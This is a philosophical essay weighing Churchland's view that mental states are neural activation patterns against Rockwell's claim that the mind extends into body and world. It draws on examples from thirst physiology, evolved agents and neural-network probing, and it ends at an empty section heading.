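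Clark and David Chalmers made a stronger claim in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They pointed out that the outside world is passive in the Twin Earth story. If the woman were suddenly moved to Twin Earth, her beliefs would still be about water from Earth. They were interested instead in things outside the head that drive a person's thinking while it happens. Taking such a thing away, they argued, lowers the person's competence, just as removing part of her brain would. They concluded that the whole coupled process is cognitive.

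As Gertler explains, Clark and Chalmers first argue that a device outside the brain, such as a calculator that someone always carries and uses, can be part of her cognitive processing. Their more contentious claim is that particular beliefs can be outside the brain too. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and sets off. Clark and Chalmers say he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because he always has the notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts what he has written in it.

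Rockwell agrees that the mind can extend beyond the skin, but he doesn't want a checklist for deciding what belongs to it. He thinks a single boundary drawn somewhere outside the brain is probably even more misleading than one drawn at the brain. For Clark and Chalmers, the notebook is part of Otto's mind even while it is in his pocket. On Rockwell's view, it would presumably be part of Otto while he was using it, but an object in the world while he was looking for it.

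Stein explains that advocates of the joint-relation account also distinguish learning from acquiring a delusion by requiring a stimulus that can justify what the person comes to think. Suppose two people's brains change in the same way, so that both now think there is a fox in the garden, but one saw the fox and the other has a fever. Only the first has learned anything, and we can't tell which person that is from a description of the neural change alone. However, we can again account for this difference by making the fox part of the mental state's history, without making it part of the state.

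### Thirst and the kidneys

Rockwell's main physiological example is chemical signals that don't travel along nerves. Rockwell reports that in 1985 the neurochemists F. O. Schmitt and Candace Pert described what they called a parasynaptic system, in which cells release chemicals into the surrounding fluid, where they drift until they meet a receptor that fits them. One such chemical, angiotensin, has receptors in both the kidneys and the limbic system, a part of the brain involved in emotion. The two organs release and receive it to keep thirst in balance with the body's need for water. Insulin, which most people associate with the pancreas, is also made in the limbic system and has receptors there.

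Pert concluded that emotions are in the body as well as the head, and that she could no longer distinguish the brain from the body. Rockwell concludes more cautiously that patterns in the nervous system are necessary but not sufficient for an emotion.

The example does raise a problem for Churchland, but the problem already arises within the brain. An activation pattern specifies how active each neuron is, and the weights specify how strongly the neurons affect one another. Neither includes the chemicals in the fluid between the cells. If those chemicals alter how limbic neurons respond, then two brains with the same activity and the same connections could react differently to the next signal. A defender of claim (b) can deal with this by counting the brain's chemistry as part of the neural state, but this moves the view further from the slogan that a mental state simply is an activation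 pattern.

It is harder to show that the kidneys are part of thirst. Suppose researchers disconnected an animal's kidneys from this system and used a pump to deliver the same amounts of angiotensin to its limbic system at the same times. If the animal was just as thirsty as before, the kidneys would seem to be one way of producing thirst among others. Rockwell could answer that the pump had taken over the kidneys' role, as he says of the machine that takes over the world's role for a brain in a vat. But when different things can produce the same result, as a match and lightning can start the same sort of fire, we normally think of them as causes of the result rather than parts of it.

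Rockwell extends the argument to emotions in general. If each emotion involves its own mixture of chemicals, and cells throughout the body respond to that mixture in their own ways, he thinks we could reasonably say that this chemical exchange embodies the emotion. This would fit William James's theory that emotions consist of bodily feelings. But the argument depends on whether each emotion has a distinctive mixture. One of Rockwell's examples also fits the opposing view. Electrical stimulation of the locus coeruleus, a small region of the hindbrain, produces strong sensations of pleasure in rats and humans. The pleasure begins with a change in the brain, although the chemicals that the region releases might then affect the rest of the body.

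### A reflex in the wrong place

Stein gives a simpler example of a mental state that extends beyond the brain. When a hand touches something hot, the arm pulls it away. Stein says that the peripheral nervous system (the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord) does this by itself, and that the brain also represents the heat. He concludes that a substantial portion of the mental state occurs in the arm.

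The anatomy is wrong, because the nerves in the arm can't produce the reflex without the spinal cord, which, like the brain, is part of the central nervous system. Sensory nerves carry the signal from the hand to the spinal cord, where other neurons pass it on to motor neurons, whose fibres run back out to the muscles of the arm.

If we regard the reflex as mental, the corrected example still counts against what Stein calls neurocentrism, the view that the mind is located between our ears. But it is unclear why we should regard it as mental, since the arm can begin to move before the person feels any pain, and the pain depends on signals that continue to the brain. Even if the reflex is mental, the example doesn't refute claim (b), provided that the "neural state" includes the spinal cord and nerves as well as the brain. Stein says that both Churchland and Rockwell treat the matter as largely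 empirical, and Churchland has argued that the central nervous system handles much of our sensorimotor coordination.

### Does anything separate a cause from a part?

Rockwell distrusts the obvious reply to these examples, that the kidneys cause thirst but don't embody it, because one could give that reply whatever the evidence turned out to be. We also rely on causes when we study the brain. Damage to Broca's area impairs speech, so we conclude that this area embodies our ability to speak. If angiotensin travelling from the kidneys to the limbic system causes thirst, Rockwell asks, why should only half of that process embody the thirst? One could just as well say that most of the brain merely causes mental activity and that the pineal gland alone embodies it. He credits a similar argument to the philosopher Robert Wilson, who noted that the same reasoning would let a single neuron embody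 almost any mental state it helped to cause.

One way to tell whether something is part of thirst or a cause of it is to hold an intermediate step fixed. Suppose kidney activity causes twice as much activity in the limbic system, and an animal drinks three units of water for each unit of limbic activity. With the kidneys at 1, the limbic system is at 2 and the animal drinks 6 units. If we hold the limbic system at 2 and raise the kidneys to 5, the animal still drinks 6. The kidneys affect drinking only by changing the limbic system, so perhaps we should call kidney activity a cause of thirst and limbic activity the thirst itself.

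However, the test that excludes the kidneys also excludes most of the brain. If we hold the motor neurons fixed, changes in the visual cortex make no difference to what someone does either. By the same reasoning, the visual cortex would be only a cause of seeing, and we could continue until nothing was left of the mind except the last neurons before the muscles. This seems to me the best point in Rockwell's favour, though it shows only that this particular test fails.

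His example of the two greens, in which the light is supposed to supply a difference that a woman's brain lacks, is less successful. To identify the shades, she has to say different words or press different buttons, which requires her motor neurons to behave differently. The light can cause that difference only by affecting her nerves. If a scan found no difference, the most likely explanation would be that the scanner had missed it.

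A weaker version of the example is more plausible. The difference might appear only in how her brain activity changes as she moves her eyes and new light reaches them, not in a snapshot of her brain. Rockwell took inspiration from J. J. Gibson, who thought that the light around us contains so much information that the brain doesn't need to copy all of it. We can look again, and what we see depends on how we move.

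### One neuron and a light

A very small coupled system shows how movement can matter in this way. An agent moves along a straight track with a light at position 0. Its position, p, is its distance from the light, positive on the right and negative on the left. The agent has a single neuron, and x is how far the neuron's activity is above or below its resting level. Two equations describe how x and p change:

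dx/dt = −x − p

dp/dt = g·x

The first equation gives the rate at which the neuron's activity changes. The term −x pulls the activity back to its resting level, and −p is the input from a sensor. The second gives the agent's velocity. The number g describes how the body turns activity into movement. If g is 1, activity above the resting level moves the agent to the right. If g is −1, as it would be if someone had reversed the connections to the wheels, the same activity moves it to the left.

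Suppose the agent starts at p = 1 with x = 0. The neuron's activity begins to fall at a rate of 1, whichever body the agent has. With g = 1, negative activity moves the agent left, towards the light. The agent overshoots the light by about 0.16, turns back, and after 10 units of time is within about 0.002 of it. With g = −1, the same negative activity moves the agent right. This makes the input stronger, so the activity falls further and the agent moves faster. After 5 units of time it is about 16 from the light, and after 10 it is about 350 away.

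We can see why by combining the equations. The agent's acceleration is g times dx/dt, which works out as:

acceleration = −velocity − g × p

With g = 1, this describes a weight on a spring with friction. The spring pulls the agent towards the light and the friction brings it to rest, so the state x = 0, p = 0 is an attractor. With g = −1, the spring pushes the agent away, and the agent escapes from almost every starting point.

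Suppose the agent is at p = −1, one unit to the left of the light, and its neuron's activity is x = 0.5. In both bodies, the neuron receives the same input and its activity is rising at the same rate of 0.5. But with g = 1 the agent is approaching the light at a speed of 0.5, and with g = −1 it is moving away at that speed. If the effect on behaviour helps determine what the activity represents, an activity of 0.5 could mean something like *go to the light* in one agent and *get away from it* in the other.

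The body also helps explain the neuron's activity. With any fixed input, the activity moves straight to a single level. If we hold the agent still at p = 1, for example, it falls smoothly to −1 and stays there. When the agent can move and g = 1, the activity falls below its resting level, rises above it, and falls again in ever smaller swings. We can't explain these swings from the neuron's equation alone, because they depend on how the agent's movement changes the neuron's input.

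The example extends an earlier point about weights. What a pattern does depends on the connections leading out of it, so the defender of claim (a) had to enlarge the state space. Here g has the same mathematical role as an outgoing weight, but it belongs to a motor. If we keep enlarging the description until it includes everything that determines what a pattern does, we have no mathematical reason to stop at the edge of the network.

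It also gives no reason to call the whole system a mind. The same kind of equations can describe two pendulums hanging from one beam, and no one thinks the pendulums share a mental state. A defender of claim (b) can say that the two agents are briefly in the same neural state and that only their movements differ. Their neural states soon differ too, because their bodies have taken them to different places. So the example doesn't give us two agents who have different minds but the same neural activity throughout.

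### Agents that categorise by moving

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer (2003) analysed a larger system of this kind, a simulated agent that had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent had a round body and could move left or right as an object fell. Its eye consisted of seven rays spread over 30 degrees. When an object crossed a ray, the corresponding sensory neuron received an input, which was stronger if the object was closer.

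The seven sensory neurons fed five neurons that were all connected to one another, and these fed two motor neurons. The agent's velocity was 5 times the difference between the outputs of the two motor neurons, so the 5 corresponds to g in the one-neuron example. Beer selected the weights with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate networks and keeps those that perform better. Each agent was tested on 24 drops and scored higher if circles landed near it and diamonds landed far away.

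Seven of fourteen attempts at this task produced an agent with an average score above 90 per cent. The best agent, after 80 generations, scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 test drops and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 others with random starting positions. It first centred the object in its view, then scanned back and forth beneath it. If the object was a circle, the scans narrowed until the agent was directly underneath, but if it was a diamond, the agent eventually moved well away. The first half of the agent's path was much the same for both shapes, and the paths clearly diverged only when it reversed direction for the second time.

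The agent also mistakenly caught every diamond that started exactly above its centre. Because its body, its network and its view of the centred diamond were all symmetrical, nothing could make it move to one side rather than the other.

Beer concludes that we can't attribute the agent's behaviour to its nervous system, its body or its environment alone. He is less interested in what content a neural state might have than in how it affects the agent's response to later inputs. Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called Beer's analysis a tour de force and noted that sorting objects seems, on the surface, to be a task suited to a more traditional analysis.

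This is good evidence that a small network can sort objects by using its own movements to get the right inputs. It isn't evidence that people do it this way, and Beer says he wasn't proposing a serious model of human categorisation. Someone who prefers to draw the boundary at the network could also accept the whole analysis and say that the network categorises the object, while the scanning supplies the inputs it needs.

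In *Analysis of a Dynamical Recurrent Neural Network Evolved for Two Qualitatively Different Tasks* (2008), Izquierdo and Bührmann evolved a single network that could control two different bodies, one for walking and one for chemotaxis (steering by the concentration of a chemical). To know which behaviour a network's connections will produce, we therefore also need to know what the network is connected to.

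In later simulations, indistinguishable stretches of neural activity produced very different behaviour. Researchers could explain the difference only by studying the network together with its body and environment. This strengthens the point about x = 0.5 by extending it from activity at an instant to activity over time. If mental states were patterns of behaviour, this result would refute claim (b). But Churchland can reply that two agents in the same mental state may behave differently because their bodies differ. For example, two people may both intend to stand up, but one may be unable to because of a broken leg.

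### Coupling and constitution

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think that arguments for extending the mind usually rest on the coupling–constitution fallacy, the inference that because something interacts closely with a thinker, it is part of the thinker's mind. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, the neurons that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but aren't part of it. In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2012), Aizawa says that philosophers widely recognise the simplest version as a fallacy, but that advocates of extended cognition still underestimate how often they commit it.

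*Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) argues that we may need to know about someone's surroundings to understand her thinking, but we needn't count them as part of it. Similarly, we can't fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy isn't part of the invasion.

Rupert thinks embedded cognition, a more modest theory than extended cognition, can explain the same evidence. It says that thinking depends heavily, and often in surprising ways, on things outside the body, but takes place inside it. Suppose a man wants to speak to his best friend, who is the only other person in the room. He could compare everything in the room with a detailed memory of her face, but if he knows that nobody else is there, he can just look for something that moves. The room makes the task easier without becoming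 part of his mind. If both theories explain the evidence equally well, Rupert says we should choose embedded cognition because it requires a smaller change to what we already believe.

This is a serious challenge to Rockwell's use of the kidneys, and to any attempt to derive claim (c) directly from equations like those for the one-neuron agent. Coupling concerns only which things affect which, so we need a further reason to say that those things make up a single mental state.

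#### What makes a process cognitive?

Adams and Aizawa argue that the reason must come from the nature of the process. They propose that cognition involves non-derived content. A white flag means surrender only because people have agreed that it does, so its content derives from a convention. A thought about a tree doesn't get its content from an agreement, and nobody could arrange for a group of neurons to mean *tree* the way people did with the flag and surrender. The words in Otto's notebook get their content from convention, as the flag does.

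This condition alone doesn't exclude Otto's notebook. Adams and Aizawa require only that a cognitive process have some non-derived content, not that every part of it have such content. A process that runs through Otto's brain and his notebook meets this requirement because the part in his brain has non-derived content. To exclude the notebook, they also rely on the empirical claim that brains process information according to different principles from those of notebooks, DVD players and other tools. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive. Piredda (2017) explains in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that they accept that a mind could extend beyond the brain and deny only that ours do.

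Wilson replies with the example of the giant water bug, which injects enzymes into its prey and sucks up the resulting liquid, so much of its digestion takes place outside its body. Someone who insists that the prey's body is only a cause of digestion, and that real digestion begins inside the bug, could equally insist that only the stomach digests and that the intestines and liver merely interact with it. Wilson thinks both claims ignore how closely the parts work together. He makes the same argument about people solving Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding toy cars around a board. They look at the board, move a car and look again, and he counts the looking and moving as parts of solving the problem.

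The water bug example works because we already agree on what digestion is. If it means extracting nutrients with the help of substances the body produces, it clearly begins in the prey. We have no such agreement about thinking or feeling. If "thirst" is the process that keeps the body's water in balance, the kidneys are part of it. If it is the feeling of wanting a drink, they may only be a cause of it. Likewise, scanning is part of categorising if categorising includes everything that leads Beer's agent to treat circles and diamonds differently, but not if categorising happens only in the agent's network.

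Other philosophers have tried to say which coupled systems qualify. *Cognitive Spread*, by Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, denies that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but agrees that the argument needs a further condition. It proposes that the system as a whole must take responsibility for the meaning of what it does, which would seem to exclude both the one-neuron agent and the kidneys. Kirchhoff (2014) looks instead to explanations of how a system's organisation gives it abilities that its parts lack. The swings in the neuron's activity are a simple example of this dependence on organisation, but organisation alone can't be enough, since a thermostat and a heated room are also organised.

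#### Rockwell's reply

Rockwell (2010), in *Extended cognition and intrinsic properties*, argues that the critics' charge of fallacy is itself fallacious. He grants that his evidence doesn't rule out drawing the mind's boundary at the skull or the skin, but argues that it shows the case for doing so was always weak. The intuition that the mind must be in the head no longer supports the identity theory, he thinks, so the theory's defenders now have the burden of proof. He also regards the idea that brains have intrinsic mental powers as a temporary device for beginning research, and concludes that the line between mind and world is practical and changeable.

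This is a fair answer to someone who simply assumes that the mind stops at the skull, but it doesn't answer Rupert, who argues that moving the boundary gains us nothing. To answer him, Rockwell needs cases in which the wider description explains more. The evolved agents are probably the best cases so far, because the path of the whole system explains why the network receives the inputs it does. Rupert could reply that an embedded theory includes the same path and the same equations. Both sides would predict the same results in all of these simulations.

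Rockwell's reply also weakens his own position. He believes there is no fact about which scientific line is the correct border of the mind. If so, claim (b) wrongly presents the edge of the nervous system as the only correct border, but claim (c) is then a recommendation to include the body and world when that is useful, not a fact that Churchland has overlooked. Wilson thinks there is an empirical fact about where the cognitive system ends in at least some cases. Rockwell can't say there is such a fact about the woman with her hand in cold water. He can say that a psychologist studying how she explores the water should probably count her hand as part of her mental state, while a surgeon looking for the source of numbness may do better to treat it as a cause.

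## Can the two accounts be combined?

Stein thinks we can use both accounts. He leaned towards eliminativism, so he was surprised when philosophers on the joint-relation side liked the two talks on which he based his paper. Their response made him reconsider how far apart the two sides were. He concludes that Churchland's detailed account of activation patterns fits well with Rockwell's extension of the mental state into the body and the world. This conclusion is bold because claims (b) and (c) contradict each other.

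### Stein's proposal

Stein begins with what Churchland and Rockwell have in common. Both describe the mind with state spaces, treat learning as a change in the space, and deny that mental content has the structure of a sentence. Their descriptions are therefore easy to write in one format. In an artificially small example, a woman with her hand in water at 5°C has two neurons with activations of 0.7 and 0.3. Churchland would describe her state as (0.7, 0.3), and Rockwell might add the temperature to get (0.7, 0.3, 5). A man has no hand, but a device in air at 20°C stimulates the severed nerve so that his two neurons have the same activations. Rockwell's description of him would be (0.7, 0.3, 20). Deleting the third number turns Rockwell's descriptions into Churchland's. But it also makes the woman's description identical to the man's, and Churchland and Rockwell disagree about whether the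 two are in the same mental state.

Both philosophers treat the role of the peripheral nerves as largely an empirical question. For example, we have to study someone's nervous system to find out which nerves help her regain her balance after a slip, because she can't tell by introspection. Stein explains that the answer matters to Churchland, who wants a child's perception to track the truth about the world. That might seem less likely if the body does a lot to shape perception. But Stein thinks Churchland needs to assume only that the world causes children to develop accurate representations, an assumption Rockwell can accept.

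This kind of research could show that Churchland attributes too much to the brain, but not that the floor is part of the mental state of the person who slips on it. As with the withdrawal reflex, a defender of claim (b) could count any nerves that turn out to matter as part of the neural state.

Stein then asks whether we may replace a description of a mental state with a description of the neural state. Churchland says we may, but Rockwell disagrees because he thinks the neural state is only part of the mental state. Stein thinks they use the words differently largely because they want to emphasise different things. He would allow the replacement as a heuristic, while recognising that the neural description is never exhaustive. For example, we could explain how someone recognises Mary by describing an activation pattern, as long as we remember that this leaves out the person's eyes and Mary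 herself.

But this gives Rockwell what he wanted, because claim (b) is false if a neural description is never exhaustive. Stein doesn't present this as a victory for Rockwell, and adds that neither side's claim can be "cleanly excised". One way to keep both claims is to make exhaustiveness relative to a question, so that a neural description could be exhaustive for explaining agnosia but not for explaining how the patient had learned whose face was whose. Rockwell could accept that too, so this isn't what he and Churchland disagree about.

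### Pragmatic pluralism

Stein recommends handling the remaining disagreement with what Rockwell calls pragmatic pluralism. We keep several theories in use, judge each by how well it serves a given purpose, and don't discard one just because it serves another purpose badly. Stein would use the joint-relation account for questions about knowledge or about what a representation refers to, and the eliminativist account for questions about the details of the neural map. He would remain non-committal on the philosophical dispute itself.

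Rockwell (1998) developed this idea as a criticism of Churchland. *Beyond Eliminative Materialism* starts from Churchland's early view of how scientific theories replace each other, in which scientists pair the terms of the old theory with terms of the new one, but the paired terms needn't refer to the same things. Rockwell compares this to an old joke in which someone asks a man whether he is the George who made a million dollars in oil. The man says "not exactly", and explains that his name is Jim, the amount was $200,000, the business was steel, and he lost the money. His answer corrects every part of the question. If every new theory corrects the previous one this completely, and Churchland is right that the process will probably never end, then every theory we ever have will be false.

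Churchland's later work on neural networks suggests a way to avoid this conclusion. Very different sets of weights may give a network equally low error. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its error is (w² − 1)² + 0.1. The error is lowest, at 0.1, when w is either 1 or −1, so training could end at either value. Churchland inferred that there may be no unique truth for a learner to reach, because the best sets of weights could be "carving up the world in quite different ways".

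Rockwell argues that if no theory is uniquely true, then no theory is simply false. Theories only have more or less merit, and even alchemy has some, because generations of alchemists adjusted it to reduce their errors. Churchland therefore can't say that beliefs might turn out not to exist, as he says of the alchemists' essences. Rockwell allows that particular statements can still be plainly false. If a medieval shop sells narwhal tusks as unicorn horns, a clerk who overlooks a box of them and tells a customer there are none is wrong, and the later discovery of narwhals doesn't make him right.

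The principle that Stein uses to reconcile the two accounts began as an argument against one of them. An eliminativist like Churchland could still accept part of it, agreeing that theories have degrees of merit but saying that common-sense psychology has so little that scientists should stop using it. The result about networks gives equal standing only to theories with equally low error. Rockwell expects common-sense psychology to survive anyway, because people need it in everyday life, where nobody can recreate laboratory conditions.

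*Method Before Ontology* defends a version of eliminativism closer to Stein's approach. The paper treats eliminativism as a method for revising psychological concepts, in which we decide what exists by looking at which concepts successful science uses. An eliminativist of this kind could work with both accounts for now and wait to see whether scientists stop needing one. But nobody who believes claim (b) could agree that neural descriptions always leave something out.

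Whether pluralism settles the dispute depends on the version. Rockwell's leaves nothing to settle, because he denies that the mind has a single correct border. Stein's only sets the dispute aside. A hiker can likewise use a geological map one day and a trail map the next without deciding which is better, but if the maps put the same summit in different places, she won't find out where it is by choosing the more convenient map for each trip.

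### Reasoning and chimpanzees

Stein also applies the shared account to reasoning, and calls this perhaps the most contentious part of his paper. He describes reasoning as the enrichment of a representation as activity passes from one population of neurons to the next, rather than as Fodor's operations on mental sentences. An example would be judging from Mary's face that she dislikes her soup. Stein thinks it is correct to describe this both as activity in certain brain regions and as the exercise of an ability.

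This suits judgments we make at a glance. It is harder to see what gets enriched when someone reasons that Mary can't have been in the garden, because it snowed last night and there are no footprints. The person has to combine separate facts, one about something missing, and Stein doesn't explain how a succession of patterns would do this.

Stein's example from comparative psychology is more promising. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others. He thinks this yes-or-no question leads people to exaggerate the differences between species. Both sides accept that chimpanzees have some social understanding and that it differs from ours. Stein would instead compare how chimpanzees and humans represent faces and emotions, and how these representations affect their behaviour. Researchers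 could then ask which differences are genetic and which come from the environment, such as growing up among language users.

In the original paper, Stein contrasted Daniel Povinelli, who denies that chimpanzees have a theory of mind as young children do, with David Leavens, whom Stein took to think they have one. In 2016 Stein added a note saying that Leavens had corrected him. Leavens denies that either children or chimpanzees have a theory of mind in Povinelli's sense. He complained that Povinelli and his colleagues judged children and chimpanzees by a double standard, which made them seem less alike than they are. The correction helps Stein's argument, because both researchers would say that chimpanzees have no theory of mind in this sense, so asking whether they have one doesn't show what the researchers disagree about.

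Stein only sketches the comparison and doesn't say how to measure the differences, but the methods for comparing networks might offer a way. Researchers could show both species pictures of a person facing a banana, a blindfolded person facing it, and a person with her back to it. The distances below are invented.

| Pair of pictures | Distance in the human space | Distance in the chimpanzee space |
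|---|---|---|
| Facing, and facing in a blindfold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Facing, and back turned | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Facing in a blindfold, and back turned | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The two people who can't see the banana are close together in the human space, while the two who are facing it are close together in the chimpanzee space. Churchland's formula gives a similarity of about 0.61. The separate distances are more informative, because they suggest that the chimpanzees are more sensitive to which way people face than to what those people can see. To avoid a double standard, though, the researchers would need to compare humans and chimpanzees with similar upbringings.

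None of this requires choosing between claims (b) and (c). Growing up among language users could change a chimpanzee's brain whether or not the language users are part of its mental state. Pluralism works well here because the dispute makes no difference to the research.

### Real vehicles, practical contents

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Frances Egan (2018) instead argues that the vehicles of representation are real, but that scientists assign contents to them partly for practical reasons. Her basic example is a machine that adds. One mapping groups the machine's physical states into symbols and describes their causal relations. For instance, the symbols for 2 and 3 cause the machine to produce the symbol for 5. A second mapping interprets the symbols by assigning numbers to them.

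When a fly passes a frog, a state of the frog's brain makes its tongue shoot out. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether this state represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks the answer depends on what we want to explain. *Fly* is useful for explaining the frog's place in its environment, and *small dark moving thing* for explaining how its visual system works. The answer also affects what counts as an error. A frog that snaps at a small dark pellet has misrepresented it if the state represents a fly, but not if the state represents a small dark moving thing.

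Egan calls such an interpretation a gloss on the scientific theory. The theory itself describes the mechanism and what normally causes its states in the frog's environment, and she thinks this is enough to explain how the frog catches flies. In *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan adds that a state could have had a different content, or none, and still been the same kind of state. The sonar network and the fruit scanner would then have the same vehicle, and we could call it a representation of mines in one and of ripe peaches in the other. Shea thinks the network's training and task determine the content, whereas Egan thinks our explanatory interests also help determine it.

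If Egan is right, claim (a) is false, because a position in a state space doesn't fix a content by itself. Churchland could still be right that the vehicles are activation patterns, and Rockwell would be right that we need to mention the environment to explain what the animal achieves. But as Rupert argued, needing to mention the flies doesn't make them part of the frog's mind, so Egan's view leaves open whether (b) or (c) is true.

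In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies object that neuroscientists can't identify the vehicles without first assigning contents. Neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with something in the experiment, such as a feature of a stimulus, and provisionally treat the activity as representing it. Later results may lead them to look at the timing of a neuron's signals instead of their rate, or at a whole population instead of single cells. Mace and Roskies argue that if contents are a matter of convenience, the vehicles we use them to find may be too. Egan answered a similar objection from a reader by saying that we may use content to describe what we want to explain without the explanation itself depending on content.

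Carrillo-Reid and colleagues' experiment with mice supports both accounts to some extent. They needed the Go stripes to find the ensemble, but it affected licking even when no stripes were shown, which suggests that it was real regardless of how they found it. However, the mice could usually do the task without it, so it is unclear whether these neurons were the vehicle or only a sample of a larger vehicle.

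Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, recommends that philosophers ask what the concept of neural representation does for neuroscience instead of what neural representation is. He argues that the concept lets scientists use the structure of the environment as a model of the brain. If a mouse walks 3 metres east and 4 metres north, the shortest way home is a straight 5-metre line to a point 3 metres west and 4 metres south. The brain of a mouse that reliably takes the shortest way must get from the first pair of distances to the second, so scientists can look for neural processes that perform this calculation.

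On this approach, questions about representation become questions about which model works better. Richmond discusses a debate about the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. Some researchers model its neurons as tuned to features of the body and the environment. Others model its activity as a trajectory that unfolds by itself through a state space, which they present as an alternative to representation. So scientists can use Churchland's mathematics without his view that the patterns have content. Richmond clarifies what such a debate is about, but we can't tell from a good model of a brain whether the brain is the whole of the mind.

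### Eliminating representation

A more radical option is to give up representations, as Chemero does. If activation patterns have no content, we needn't ask whether their position is enough to give them any. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio raised the best-known difficulty for this view in 1994. They accepted that simple robots can act without representations by responding to signals from their surroundings, but pointed out that people also think about things that send them no usable signal. Some of these are absent, such as tomorrow's coffee, and others are abstract in the sense that they share no distinctive appearance, such as the pope's belongings. It is hard to see how people deal with them unless something in the brain stands in for them.

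In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin replies that the surroundings usually contain the missing information. In his example, Benedetta lands at an airport about 60 kilometres from Milan's cathedral, which she has never visited. She can't see the cathedral and has no map of the route in her head, but she gets there by following signs and using her phone. Similarly, bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make, and some wasps use chemicals to mark places they have visited.

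Facchin also returns to Churchland's example of telling mines from rocks by their echoes. A network with no hidden layer can do this with high accuracy. Facchin concludes that the echo itself contains enough information, and that this network uses no inner representations. The result shows that the task doesn't require a region for mines, but networks that have such regions may still use them.

He also argues that the challenge proves too much. A sphere casts the same image on the retina as one twice as large and twice as far away, so by Clark and Toribio's definition, ordinary visible objects are abstract too. The robots they accepted as free of representations would then already have been dealing with abstract things.

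Facchin opposes representations, but he claims only to have removed this objection, not to have shown that brains have no representations. He sets dreams aside as exceptional because a dreamer isn't gathering information from her surroundings. But someone who wants to eliminate all representations has to explain the exceptions as well. They also have to explain Benedetta's desire to see the cathedral, which she had before she saw any signs. The signs explain how she found the cathedral, but not how she could want to see a building she had never visited.

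One direct way to combine the two accounts is to keep Churchland's rejection of beliefs and add Rockwell's claim that the mind extends beyond the brain. Eliminating representation would not combine them, because both philosophers use the concept. The combination could also help eliminativists answer the old objection that they refute themselves by asserting that there are no beliefs, since asserting something expresses a belief. They could reply that an assertion is something a speaker does with a body, a language and an audience, and that it needs no sentence-like state behind it in the brain.

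This view is consistent, but its supporters have to give up claim (b). They can do so because Churchland's eliminativism combines two separate ideas: that there are no sentence-like beliefs, and that the neural state is the whole of the mental state. Only the second conflicts with including the body and the world. Rockwell would still object to the first, because he thinks people are entitled to keep talking about beliefs as long as they find it useful.

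## What do a trained network's activations show about what it represents?

Researchers can record every activation and weight in an artificial network, whereas nobody can record everything that happens in a brain. They can also run the network again on the same input and change any number to see what happens. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this gives people who interpret AI systems an advantage over people who interpret one another. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour, is therefore a good place to test Churchland's idea that a position in a state space has a content.

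### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. To find out whether a layer's activations distinguish pictures with cats from those without, they show the network thousands of pictures, record the layer's pattern for each one, and label it *cat* or *no cat*. They train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, as the alarm unit in the sonar network does. Unlike the alarm unit, the probe is not part of the network, and its output has no effect on the network.

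In a well-known early case, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, then used probes to work out from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses this network to connect probes with informational theories of representation. It argues that if representing something means carrying information about it, language models face no special obstacle to representing the world.

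*Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that researchers usually take a successful probe to show that the model has learned information relevant to the property, although the score also depends on the choice of probe and dataset. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes the inference precise. Call the property Z and the activations h. The information that h carries about Z is our uncertainty about Z before we look at h, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

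I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be smaller than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. If half the pictures contain cats, the uncertainty about whether a picture contains one is 1 bit before the activations are known. A probe with an expected error of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a cat is present. A probe that fails shows much less, because a different probe might have succeeded.

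A probe can also succeed by luck. Suppose three pictures produce the patterns (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a layer of two units. However we divide the pictures into two groups, a straight line can separate the groups. A linear probe can therefore classify all three correctly even if the groups reflect something irrelevant, such as whether someone took the picture on a Tuesday. Only testing the probe on new pictures would show that it had succeeded by luck. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a related problem with larger models. They report that Gröger and colleagues proved that the number of possible accidental correlations between activations and a property grows with the model's size, and found that some of the apparent alignment between large models was an artefact.

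Harding adds that a single pattern carries no information by itself. The pattern (0.7, 0.3) can reduce our uncertainty only if the layer could have produced other patterns, and only relative to some way of decoding them. She therefore treats the whole set of patterns a layer produces during a task as the primary vehicle of the information. Her view is open to Facchin's objection that merely possible patterns can't be parts of a physical vehicle.

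### Directions and sparse features

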